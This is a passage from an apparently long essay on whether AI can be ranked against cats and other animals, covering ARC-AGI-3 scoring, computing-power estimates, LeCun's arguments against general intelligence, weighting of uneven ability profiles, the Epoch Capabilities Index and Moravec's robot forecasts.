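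LeCun has come to a similar view. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), which he wrote with Goldfeder, Wyder and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv, proposes measuring AI by how quickly it learns new skills and tasks. They argue that a checklist of abilities would never end, because there is always another to test. Their goal is a system that could learn to outdo people at anything people can do, and could also learn useful things that people can't. They say their definition is close to Chollet's, but they reject his use of human performance as the benchmark.

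This definition looks promising for comparing animals with machines because it doesn't depend on the learner's body, but it leaves open what to count. The mice that learned their labyrinth after about ten drinks were far ahead of the small neural network that needed 100,000 steps, if we count attempts. The network might win if we count minutes, because a computer can run that many steps of a simple maze very quickly.

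Learning speed also depends on the skill being learned. Mice learn mazes far faster than standard laboratory tasks, so even a single mouse doesn't have one learning speed. Averaging across tasks would again require choosing a weight for each one.

### ARC-AGI-3

The best-developed test of this kind is ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar games that GPT-6 Astra learned to play. It comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded. According to the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), counting actions allows "a standardized comparison between biological and artificial agents". People are the only biological agents in the comparison so far.

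Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours. The player can press a few keys, click on a square or sometimes undo a move, and nothing changes until the player acts. The player gets no instructions, even for the controls. Each game has at least six levels, and the later ones combine ideas from the earlier ones. The designers left out letters, numbers and familiar symbols, such as a picture of a key. They assumed only what they call core knowledge, including the idea that objects persist and move, simple geometry, and basic physics such as gravity and bouncing.

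The score compares a system's number of actions with that of people playing for the first time. *Schema* (2026) explains that any excess over the human number incurs a quadratic penalty. For a level that a system completes with more actions than the human baseline,

level score = (human actions / system's actions)²

A system that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more.

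In March 2026 people could solve all the games and the best AI systems scored below 1%. By December that had changed completely.

| System | How it played | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Best AI systems, March | Standard test | Under 1% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | ARC Prize's harness | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | OpenAI's harness | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | OpenAI's adapter | 100% |
| Tufa Labs, December | Offline competition | 72.56% |

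A harness is the program that connects a model to the game and manages what it can remember. ARC Prize explains that its standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it selects. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the same model gained 37 points when its harness was changed. The result belongs to the model and harness together, so the headline goes too far in crediting only the harness, which can't play without a model. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that the newer model was the first to reach 100%.

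The competition had different rules. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports that each entry had nine hours on a single graphics processor, with no internet connection, and played games that the entrants had never seen. Faisal (2026) gives the winner's score in *ARC Prize 2026*.

If intelligence is speed of learning, measured by the number of actions taken, then AI is now at the human level on these games. This is strong evidence against the claim that language models can only repeat what they have memorised. It doesn't put AI above a cat in general, because the games leave out most of what cats are good at. The designers made them turn-based so that reflexes wouldn't matter, and kept the controls simple so that nobody would fail for lack of dexterity. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and AI critic, was impressed by GPT-6 Astra's performance but expects it to have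 many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world (*Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, 2026).

The scoring also suits some learners better than others. Only actions count, so a model can think for any length of time between moves. ARC Prize spent $26,000 on GPT-6 Astra's run with the standard harness, or about $470 for each of the 55 games in that set, most of which a person can finish in minutes. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* points out that the scoring also penalizes exploration, because every exploratory action adds to the total. Tolman's rats learned their maze by wandering through it without reward, and this scoring would have counted that wandering against them.

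Nobody has given an animal a test comparable to ARC-AGI-3. An experimenter could put cats, and then a robot, in a series of unfamiliar rooms, each with a new trick for reaching food, and count the actions each takes to succeed. This would compare how fast cats and robots learn physical tasks, but the test would differ from ARC-AGI-3, and there would still be no rule for combining the two scores.

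### Evolution and pretraining

Chollet's definition accounts for what a system knew at the start, so anyone applying it has to decide what counts as the start. A kitten that learns to climb a bookcase in an afternoon has ancestors that climbed trees for millions of years. A language model that works out a new game in a few dozen moves has already trained on more text than a person could read in 400,000 years.

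If experience counts only from the start of the test, the cat and the model are both fast learners, each at its own kind of task. If it counts from birth for the cat and from the beginning of training for the model, the cat needs far less experience for what it learns. If evolution counts as well, the cat's advantage shrinks or disappears. But then the model's total should grow too, because people wrote its training text using brains that evolution had shaped, so it isn't obvious how far back to count.

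It is tempting to say that evolution is to a cat what pretraining is to a model. The amounts of information involved suggest otherwise. A cat's genome has about 2.5 billion letters, and each can be one of four, so it holds at most

2.5 billion × 2 bits = 5 billion bits ≈ 625 million bytes

A cat's genome would fit on an old CD, and much of it has nothing to do with the brain. GPT-3.5, an old model, has 175 billion adjustable numbers. At two bytes each, they take up 350 billion bytes, about 560 times as much as the genome. The genome is too small to store what the cat's ancestors saw and did. It can only store instructions for growing a brain, including instructions that make it learn certain things easily. In this respect, evolution resembles the engineers' work of designing the network, and the cat's own life resembles pretraining.

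Pretraining does resemble evolution in another respect. It happens once, and every copy of the model then starts with the results, much as every kitten starts with a cat's genome. A cat can't pass on its memory of a particular bookcase. So pretraining doesn't exactly match either evolution or an animal's own learning, and the right starting point for counting experience depends on the question. If the question is which of the two will pick up a new task sooner, the count should start at the test, as it does in ARC-AGI-3. When LeCun compares models with children, he is usually asking which design gets more out of its experience, and that requires counting everything since birth or the start of training.

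The test's designers know that earlier practice can make scores misleading. In the previous version, the puzzles were grids of numbers that stood for colours. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3, the model used the right colours in its reasoning although nobody had told it which number meant which colour. The designers concluded that the puzzles or close imitations were well represented in its training data. They made the new games much less alike for this reason, and kept most of them private. But a developer could still train a model on large numbers of similar games. Marcus complained in September that little was known about how GPT-6 Astra works, so practice may explain more of its scores than the word "unfamiliar" suggests.

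### Computing power

Computing power has the advantage that people can at least try to estimate it for both brains and machines. LeCun made a comparison of this sort in Dubai in February 2024, according to Climateer Investing. He said a house cat's brain has about 800 million neurons, each with about 2,000 synapses, or connections to other neurons:

800,000,000 × 2,000 = 1.6 × 10¹² synapses

LeCun treated a synapse as equivalent to a parameter, one of a language model's adjustable numbers, and said the largest models had about as many parameters as a cat has synapses. GPT-4 reportedly consisted of eight models with 220 billion parameters each, or 1.76 trillion in total, which is close to the cat's total. This compares their size but doesn't show how much computing either does. LeCun evidently doesn't think that size determines intelligence, since he put cats well ahead on reasoning in the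 same talk.

Converting size to computing power also requires knowing how often the neurons fire and how many calculations it would take to imitate a signal crossing a synapse. Both are very uncertain, and the table uses rough but defensible values for them.

| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 250 million (cortex only) | 800 million |
| Synapses per neuron | 2,000 | 5,500 |
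| Signals per neuron per second | 0.1 | 10 |
| Calculations per signal at each synapse | 1 | 100 |
| Calculations per second | 5 × 10¹⁰ | 4.4 × 10¹⁵ |

The high estimate is nearly 100,000 times the low one. A language model does roughly two calculations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition. If a model the size of GPT-4 used all its parameters and wrote 50 tokens a second, it would do

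1.76 × 10¹² × 2 × 50 ≈ 1.8 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second

This figure lies within the cat's range, but so would one a hundred times smaller or ten times larger. The evidence is therefore compatible with about as much computing power as a cat, much more, or much less.

Synapses are also only loosely equivalent to parameters. A cat's synapses can change as it learns to open a cupboard, but a model's parameters normally stay fixed after training. Most of the neurons outside the cortex are tiny cells in the cerebellum with only a few incoming connections each, so 2,000 synapses per neuron is probably too high for the whole brain.

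This kind of comparison had already caused a row in November 2009, when an IBM team under Dharmendra Modha announced that it had simulated a network on the scale of a cat's cortex. The network had about 1.6 billion neurons and nearly 9 trillion synapses. The simulation ran hundreds of times slower than a real brain, even on one of the world's fastest supercomputers. Henry Markram, who led a rival project in Switzerland to simulate brain tissue in much more detail, wrote to IBM's chief technology officer and called the claim a hoax. He objected that each simulated neuron was just a point that followed a simple equation, with none of the branches and chemical machinery of a real one.

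Markram had his own project to defend, and the IBM team could reply that it had claimed to match a cat's cortex in scale, not in behaviour. The simulation had more than six times the 250 million cortical neurons that researchers later counted in a cat. But it couldn't hunt, climb or find its way home, and headlines about a computer as powerful as a cat's brain gave people a very different impression.

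The basic trouble with computing power as a measure of intelligence is that a system can waste it or use it for something else. A supercomputer that forecasts the weather does far more calculations than a laptop playing chess, but it can't play chess. Although larger brains do go with better problem-solving among primates, primate brains are built on much the same plan, and there is no reason to expect the same relationship between a brain and a data centre.

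### LeCun's case against general intelligence

None of these measures gives a single ranking, which fits LeCun's argument that no intelligence is general, whether human, animal or artificial. He has also repeatedly ranked AI below cats, which seems inconsistent with that argument.

Goldfeder and colleagues give the fullest statement of his view. They argue that people seem general because people judge generality by what humans can do, and have only each other for comparison. Magnus Carlsen is widely regarded as the best chess player in history, yet it isn't hard to write a program that plays much better. He is good only compared with other humans, who are bad at chess. Many animals can also do things that people can't, such as finding their way by echoes.

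For the mathematical part of the argument, LeCun cited the "no free lunch" theorems in a discussion with Manyika. These theorems show that no learning method is better than any other when averaged over all possible problems. Suppose a method is given 0, 1, 0, 1 and predicts 0. For every possible world in which 0 comes next, there is another in which 1 does, so the method is right half the time across all of them. To do better than chance, a method has to assume something about the world, and it will do worse wherever that assumption is false.

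In December 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to do well in all computable environments. He added that brains "are in fact extremely general". Goldfeder and colleagues summarise the objection as the claim that a brain is general in the way a Turing machine is, because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data.

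LeCun and his co-authors reply in their February 2026 paper that people are general in neither sense, and that we feel general "because we can't perceive our blind spots." Even if a brain could in theory learn anything computable, a real person has limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

Generality in the theoretical sense, the ability to compute anything computable given unlimited time and memory, isn't much use as a measure. A home computer from the 1980s also has this ability, and nobody would call it intelligent for that reason. If this is what makes a brain general, generality can't distinguish a person from a home computer.

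But their own standard is too demanding. Almost all possible problems have no pattern, so nobody could learn to solve them, and failing at them isn't a blind spot. LeCun comes close to conceding this when he tells Manyika that, by any measure of complexity, almost everything is random. The no-free-lunch theorems treat all those patternless worlds as equally likely. Legg and Hutter's measure avoids this by giving more weight to worlds with a simple structure. Among problems with some pattern and some use, one system can be broader than another. A person is broader than Deep Blue, and LeCun's argument gives no reason to doubt it. Hassabis seems to mean something like this by "extremely general", though the appeal to Turing machines is a poor way to defend it.

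### Can he rank AI below a cat?

Someone who denies that intelligence is general can still rank systems on a particular ability, just as someone who denies that athletic ability is general can still say that a penguin runs worse than a cat. In *Daedalus*, LeCun names only physical understanding and planning. If his comparison is only about those two abilities, it is consistent with his other views. "Physical planning" would be more exact than "planning", since language models now do well on formal planning problems.

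He also describes what AI lacks as a kind of intelligence that both people and animals have. This description doesn't require a ladder of intelligence either, just as an octopus can control eight arms without ranking above people.

His more famous remarks don't fit so well. IBM reports that at the Paris summit in early 2025, he introduced his remark about cats and rats with "Never mind trying to reproduce human intelligence." That treats human intelligence as more of what cats have. If human and cat intelligence are each a specialised set of abilities, a machine could acquire many human abilities without having a cat's, and theorem-proving programs suggest that this has happened.

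The 2026 paper makes the problem worse for LeCun. It argues that the AI that folds proteins shouldn't be the one that folds laundry, because a specialist will do each job better. By that reasoning, a system that proves theorems isn't worse because it can't climb onto a shelf. LeCun can criticise it for lacking a cat's abilities only if it needs them for its own work, or if someone wants a machine that does what cats do. Many people, including the investors in his company, do want such a machine. But a household robot that can't handle stairs is bad at its job whether or not cats are more intelligent than AI.

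## Uneven abilities and what a ranking requires

Watching a household robot and a cat on the stairs is enough to compare how well they handle them. Ranking their overall intelligence requires combining many such results, and observing cats and robots doesn't determine which abilities to count or how much weight to give each.

### Total orders, partial orders and dominance

In a total order, every member ranks above, below or level with every other. Body weight puts all animals in a total order, and a ladder of intelligence would have to do the same. In a partial order, some pairs have no ranking. Descent is a partial order, since a grandmother comes before her grandson, but neither of two cousins comes before the other. The cousins aren't level either, because then one cousin's children would have to come after the other cousin, and they don't.

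Scores on several abilities also give a partial order, called dominance. One system dominates another if it does at least as well on every ability and better on at least one. An adult cat probably dominates a three-week-old kitten, so we can rank them without deciding whether climbing matters more than hunting. A system that dominates another has the higher weighted average whatever the weights, as long as they are all positive. If neither system dominates the other, each comes first under some choice of weights.

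Dominance is rare when abilities have nothing to do with one another. If two systems are equally likely to win on each of *n* unrelated abilities, the chance that one of them wins on all *n* is

2 × (1/2)ⁿ

or one in eight for four abilities and one in 512 for ten. It is much more common if whoever wins at one thing tends to win at the rest. This is why a general factor, whether in animals or in machines, makes a ladder more plausible.

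### An invented cat and an invented model

Suppose a cat and a language model take tests of four abilities, each marked out of 10. One ability is causal learning, which means working out what makes things happen. The scores are made up.

| | Navigation | Movement | Causal learning | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 9 | 8 | 7 | 0 |
| Model | 2 | 4 | 6 | 10 |

The cat is ahead on three abilities and the model on one, so neither dominates. With equal weights, the averages are

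cat: (9 + 8 + 7 + 0) / 4 = 6.0
model: (2 + 4 + 6 + 10) / 4 = 5.5

and the cat leads. If language counts twice, they are

cat: (9 + 8 + 7 + 2 × 0) / 5 = 4.8
model: (2 + 4 + 6 + 2 × 10) / 5 = 6.4

and the model leads. The order flips as soon as language counts for more than 1.2 times as much as each of the other abilities. Neither the cat nor the model has changed, and no further experiment on either would show which weight is right.

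A ranking can also give some abilities more weight without anyone choosing to. A tester who scores reading and writing separately counts language twice. Adding a test of smell, on which the cat gets 9 and the model 0, puts the cat back in front by 5.5 to 5.3, even with language still counting double. The marking scheme matters too, because a 9 for finding the way home is not obviously equal to a 9 for writing an essay.

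### Jagged profiles

Real AI systems are at least as uneven as the invented one, and the usual word for this is "jagged". The word became popular through a 2023 experiment in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and colleagues gave business tasks to 758 management consultants. Consultants who used GPT-4 worked faster and better on most tasks. But on one task chosen to be beyond GPT-4's abilities, they were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer than consultants without it. The researchers called the boundary of GPT-4's abilities a "jagged technological frontier" because tasks that looked equally hard fell on different sides of it. In 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described the models themselves as having "jagged intelligence". Bhatia (2026) uses the phrase in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* for systems with powerful abilities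 that still make basic blunders.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) presents the best-known ability profile. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its test covers ten broad abilities, each worth ten points, from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of human test results.

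| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 dominates GPT-4 because it scores at least as well on every line of the list, so no weighting could put GPT-4 ahead. But GPT-5 doesn't clearly dominate a cat. A cat would score zero on reading and mathematics, but GPT-5 scored zero on storing new long-term memories, and a cat can learn which cupboard holds its food and still know months later. The memory tests include recalling stories and films, so someone would have to design a version for cats. The list also leaves out movement and touch, which include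 much of what cats are best at, because Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to measure minds rather than motors or sensors.

The scale also stops at the human level. GPT-5 gets the maximum ten points for mathematics on tests that run from arithmetic to calculus, so a system that proved the Riemann hypothesis could not score higher.

These scores are old by AI standards. The project's website, which Hendrycks and colleagues maintain, still lists only GPT-4 and GPT-5. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd expected GPT-5.4 to do better than GPT-5 when running as an agent, particularly on memory, but doubted that it would reach 100%. An agent's saved notes resemble what Hendrycks and colleagues call "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength to cover for a weakness. They worry that people will mistake the workaround for the ability. That distinction matters for judging whether a machine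 has the same mechanism as a cat, but much less for judging whether it can do the same job.

### One profile, three totals

Hendrycks and colleagues admit that weighting the abilities equally is only one reasonable choice. They also warn that a total score could mislead, since a system that scored 90% overall but zero on long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the score for each ability alongside the total.

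Even with equal weights, the total depends on how the scores are averaged. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that the ordinary average lets a strength make up for any weakness, however severe. Low scores pull down the geometric mean (the *n*th root of the product of the *n* scores) more than the ordinary average, and they pull down the harmonic mean further still. From almost the same profile (Fourati's starting total is 58%, not 57%), GPT-5 gets 58% by the ordinary average, 16% by the geometric mean and 0% by the harmonic mean.

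The 16% depends heavily on how Fourati handles zeros. A true geometric mean would also be 0%, because anything multiplied by zero is zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing a zero with a tiny positive number. Using one-millionth of full marks gives 16%, while one-thousandth would give about 31%.

The choice of average can also reverse the order of the invented cat and model. The cat led by 6.0 to 5.5 on the ordinary average with equal weights. By the geometric mean, the cat gets 0 because it has no language, and the model gets

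(2 × 4 × 6 × 10)^(1/4) ≈ 4.7

Fourati argues that a mind with a severe weakness shouldn't count as general, and Hendrycks and colleagues compare intelligence to an engine whose weakest part limits its power. This is persuasive for jobs that need every ability. An assistant that forgets everything overnight will be bad at running an office. But many jobs need only some abilities, and a system that can barely read a clock can still do number theory. Which average is fair depends on the job, so anyone ranking minds still has to say what the ranking is for.

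### Recent feats and failures

Leading models read analogue clocks correctly only about half the time, according to a figure from Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026*, quoted by the Ukrainian site InternetUA. The same models could already answer doctoral-level science questions. Newer models may read clocks better.

AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) collects the results that OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra in September. The model scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems; 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs; and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Percentages from different tests aren't comparable, so the gaps between these scores don't measure how uneven the model's abilities are. Scores on a test can be low because the tasks are long or the marking is strict,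 and a person might do worse on it than the model did. To show that a model's abilities are unusually uneven, researchers need scores for people on the same tests.

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, has made some comparisons of that kind. Its latest results appeared in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review, AI is still improving exponentially on tasks that a computer can check, such as coding. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its researchers considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers train models by rewarding correct answers, which is much harder when the answers can't be checked automatically.

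Human abilities are also uneven, unless they are measured by a human standard. A pocket calculator is better than almost everyone at long division, though worse at almost everything else. LeCun and his co-authors make a similar point about chess when they argue that human intelligence is specialised. Unevenness alone doesn't rule out a ranking, because two systems with similar strengths and weaknesses can still be ranked, as GPT-4 and GPT-5 can. Ranking is harder when each system is strong where the other is weak, as seems to be the case with cats and language models.

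The term "AI" also covers many systems. In September OpenAI disclosed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. As AGI Society points out, a stronger internal model produced the proof and GPT-6 Astra then formalised and checked it, so the proof shouldn't be counted among Astra's own abilities. Someone who credits "AI" with the Riemann hypothesis, espresso-making robots and Alpine hikes is describing a set of abilities that no single machine has, whereas a cat hunts and climbs with one brain. A fair comparison would set the best abilities of all AI systems against the best abilities of all animals, including an eagle's eyesight and a nutcracker's memory.

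### Ranking AI models against one another

There is strong evidence that AI models, at least, fall into something close to a single order. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calculated how similarly different benchmarks rank the same models. The median rank correlation was 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, such as mathematics and coding, and 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.68 means that the better of two models on one benchmark will also be better on the other about three times in four. Both correlations are far higher than the average of 0.185 between individual animals' scores on different cognitive tests.

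Epoch AI uses this pattern to give each model one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out, resembles the one exam boards use to compare pupils who sat different papers. It gives each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, the model's expected score on the benchmark is then

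expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The slope determines how sharply the benchmark separates models near that point. ARC-AGI (the puzzles that came before the ARC-AGI-3 games) and WeirdML both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.21 and 0.08. Going from an ECI of 140 to 150 raises the expected score from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML.

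A computer finds the values of *C*, *D* and *α* that best fit all the scores at once. Two models that never took the same test can still get comparable numbers if other models link the tests they did take. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The zero point is arbitrary, as it is in degrees Celsius, so a model at 150 isn't 15% more capable than one at 130.

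The index distinguishes well between generations of models but poorly between models with similar scores. According to Epoch AI, Claude Fable 5 led in June 2026 with 162.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro had 161.7, but each score's uncertainty range was about 159 to 165. Newer models have since passed both. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard and warn that overall scores contain a lot of noise, which makes it hard to tell real differences from chance variation in testing.

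### How much one factor explains

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis, the method researchers used to find a general score among primates. The first component accounted for about half the variance in benchmark scores, and every benchmark counted positively towards it. Only one other component stood out from what random data would produce, and it was borderline. Models that scored high on it were good at working as agents but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all versions of Claude, which is why the component is called "Claudiness".

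Other analyses have found anything from one dominant factor to several. In 2023, David Ilić found that a single factor explained 85% of the variance in scores among more than 1,200 models. The same year, Ryan Burnell and colleagues found that three factors, for reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling, fitted the scores of 29 models better than one did. The share of variance that one factor explains depends on which models and benchmarks are included, so neither 50% nor 85% applies to AI in general.

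Differences in release date inflate all these correlations. Among children aged five to fifteen, those with bigger feet know more words, because older children have both. Epoch AI notes that models released years apart differ on almost any task. A sample from 2023 to 2026 will therefore show high correlations even between abilities that have little to do with each other.

Epoch AI also considers two explanations for the general factor. In what it calls the "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on everything, so improving it improves the whole model. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them, so developers pay to improve them all at once. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. The Claude component is weak evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models didn't also become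 exceptional at mathematics. Developers' spending on specialised training data also suggests the contingent world.

### Why the index doesn't extend to cats

The index that puts AI models on a common scale assumes dominance, because its formula gives the model with the higher *C* a higher expected score on every benchmark. That's a reasonable approximation for systems like GPT-4 and GPT-5, but it is false for the invented cat and model. No pair of values for *C* could make the cat better at navigation and the model better at language. Fitting the index to their scores would still produce two numbers, but they would mostly reflect which tests were on the list.

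Even people are hard to place on a single scale with AI models. In 2024 ordinary people could solve many ARC-AGI puzzles that the leading models could not, while those models answered doctoral-level science questions on which most people could only guess. Epoch AI's *FAQ* notes that a highly specialised model may get a low score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) despite being very capable in its own field. A cat would be an extreme case of such specialisation.

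CheeseBench, the set of rodent experiments in text form, shows how quickly a ranking fails when it includes an unfamiliar kind of system. The simple table-keeping program that beat most of the leading language models on the shuttle box also scored 98% on the lever-pressing test, but Bugaud reports that it scored 0% on every maze. Readers would learn little about the program from its overall average of 31.2%, which is lower than the 38.0% for acting at random.

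For a common scale to work, each test also has to measure the same ability in everyone who takes it, which psychologists call measurement invariance. An English vocabulary test measures the size of a native speaker's vocabulary, but for a native French speaker it mostly measures how much English they have learned, so a score of 40 out of 60 means different things for the two people. The water maze has this problem because it tests a rat's memory, but the text version gives a model the platform's location.

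Researchers check for invariance by fitting the same statistical model to each group and seeing whether the tests behave alike. For the index to be invariant, each benchmark would need the same difficulty and slope for cats as for language models. That is very unlikely, because the easiest tests for one group would be among the hardest for the other. Checking would also require many cats and many tests that both groups could take.

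The general factor among models could be real and still not apply to cats. Language models have similar designs, they learn from much the same text, and developers push them towards the same benchmarks. If the contingent explanation is right, the factor partly reflects what customers pay for, which doesn't shape the abilities of cats. If the deep explanation is right, a single quantity may make one language model better than another at everything, but there is no reason to assume that the same quantity makes one cat cleverer than another.

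### Chimpanzees and frogs

The obvious reply is that people often rank minds with uneven abilities, and others accept the rankings. Almost everyone would call a chimpanzee cleverer than a frog. The chimpanzee isn't better at everything, since the frog is better at catching flies with its tongue, but it would be pedantic to reject the ranking for that reason.

I think the reply is right about the frog, and the arithmetic shows why.

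Suppose a chimpanzee leads a frog by five points on nine of ten abilities, and the frog leads by five on the tenth, catching flies. The frog comes out ahead only if catching flies counts for more than nine times as much as each of the other abilities. Hardly anyone would give it that much weight when judging cleverness, so the chimpanzee ranks higher under almost any reasonable weighting. For the invented cat and model, a weight of 1.2 was enough to reverse the order.

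A rough ranking is legitimate when it holds under every reasonable weighting of the abilities, and when extending or splitting the list of abilities doesn't change it. It's also legitimate when a purpose determines the weights. For example, a farmer who wants the mice out of a barn can say that a cat is better than any AI system without needing a theory of intelligence.

The claim that AI is below a cat may once have passed the first test. Deep Blue could only play chess, and the best image-recognition networks of 2012 could only label photographs. A cat was ahead of these machines in the same way that a chimpanzee is ahead of a frog. Cats no longer have that kind of lead, because today's systems are better at language, mathematics, programming and formal planning, which are close to the centre of what most people mean by intelligence. Cats are still better at climbing, hunting and getting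 around a cluttered house. The ranking depends on how these two groups of abilities are weighed, and sensible people disagree about that.

For the same reason, the correction "AI is above a cat" depends on what "intelligence" means. AI is above a cat if the word means reasoning with symbols, but below one if it means skilful action in the physical world.

### Comparisons that make sense

A comparison between AI and a cat has a definite answer if it specifies one ability, the same task for both, and the conditions. An example is "No four-legged robot on sale can get onto an unfamiliar bookcase as reliably as a healthy adult cat." This claim may be false, but we could settle it by having robots and cats try the same bookcase.

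The ability being ranked has to be fairly narrow, because even navigation involves several skills. A robot vacuum may navigate a flat floor very well but be unable to climb a step. The task also has to demand the same skills, and tasks with the same name may not. For example, completing a radial-arm maze in text takes fewer skills than completing one on foot.

A comparison between an animal and a machine should state the conditions under which each was tested. Constantin reports that GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on its harness, and a cat's result depends on whether it is hungry, whether it knows the room and how many practice runs it has had. The comparison should also name the machine and the date, since claims about "AI" go out of date within months.

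Comparisons across several abilities can make sense too, if they list the results separately. A report that a robot matched a cat at finding food on the floor, did worse at reaching a shelf and recovered faster from a locked joint would be more informative than any total score, and readers could apply their own weights. "AI is less intelligent than a cat" is not a specific claim until someone chooses the abilities and their weights, and two people who choose differently can both be right.

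## What animal levels can tell a forecaster

Forecasters usually want to know when AI will match people at most things, or at scientific research. Many have used whole animals as calibration points, meaning achievements that help them judge how far off later ones are. If robots reached the level of an insect in 1990 and a lizard in 2010, for example, forecasters might use those dates to estimate when robots will reach the level of a mouse, a monkey and a person. LeCun uses the cat in much the same way, except that AI hasn't reached that level.

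### Moravec's lizard, mouse and monkey

Hans Moravec, the roboticist behind Moravec's paradox, drew up the best-known schedule of this kind. He started from the retina, because he knew how many computer instructions a robot needed to do similar work. As he explains in Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots*, written in about 2008, the retina checks about a million patches of an image for edges or movement ten times a second, and a program needs at least 100 instructions for each check:

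1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions per second

Moravec estimated that matching the retina would take 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the retina's processing layer, so matching the whole brain would take 75 million MIPS, which he rounded up to 100 million.

He expected four generations of general-purpose robots. The dates below are from his 1999 book *Robot*, and the figures for computing power are from the later article.

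| Level | Date | Computing power | What the robot could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard | 2010 | 20,000 MIPS | Simple chores, with no ability to adapt |
| Mouse | 2020 | 100,000 MIPS | Learn from reward and punishment |
| Monkey | 2030 | 5 million MIPS | Rehearse tasks in a simulation |
| Human | 2040 | 100 million MIPS | Reason abstractly |

Moravec's dates were not firm. *Robots*, a set of his slides from the early 2000s, puts the lizard-level robot in 2020 and the robots at the level of larger mammals in 2030. The animal labels were also imprecise. His essay *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000) puts a rat's brain at about 50,000 MIPS, half of what he gave the mouse-level robot. That robot also would not have matched a mouse, since it learned only from reward and punishment, while Tolman's rats learned their maze without any food.

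Moravec defended this order by arguing that natural intelligence evolved in small steps through a chain of animals that all managed to survive, so engineers could follow the same path without a grand theory to guide them. He compared the memory of large computers with the number of neurons in the largest nervous systems, and found that computer memory grew about as much in a decade as neuron counts had in 100 million years. He concluded that robots were repeating evolution ten million times faster.

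In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson, 1998), the economist Robin Hanson objected that Moravec's examples of progress keeping pace with hardware, such as chess and speech recognition, came from fields that researchers already thought were short of computing power. Other fields might be short of knowledge, which faster computers wouldn't supply on schedule. Moravec replied that the founders of AI had made a "giant mistake" in trying to get full intelligence from "the conscious surface of human thought". He wanted to build robots from the bottom up, as evolution had built brains.

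Hardware reached Moravec's targets early, but robots did not keep up. A top graphics card for a home computer now does about 100 trillion calculations a second, which is his figure for a human brain and 2,000 times his figure for a rat's. Moravec said it would count against his view if robots still lacked some animal skills after computers had enough power to match a whole brain. Climbing and squeezing through clutter seem to be such skills. But his estimates of the brain's computing power may be far too low, and robots may lack training data rather than some ability that only brains have. Still, computing power alone wasn't enough to produce a robot with a mouse's abilities by the date he forecast.

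### Einstein and the mouse

Even if the order is right, a forecaster needs to know how far apart the levels are. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, discussed this in his 2017 essay "Where the Falling Einstein Meets the Rising Mouse". On Yudkowsky's line, the mouse is far below the chimpanzee, but the village idiot is almost level with Einstein. An AI that took ten years to get from mouse to chimpanzee might therefore get from village idiot to Einstein almost overnight.

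Alexander had found this convincing until he saw evidence from Katja Grace, who studies the history of AI progress. Chess programs took decades to get from beating weak players to beating the world champion. If that was typical, the human range was much wider than Yudkowsky's diagram suggested. Alexander considers several possible reasons in the essay.

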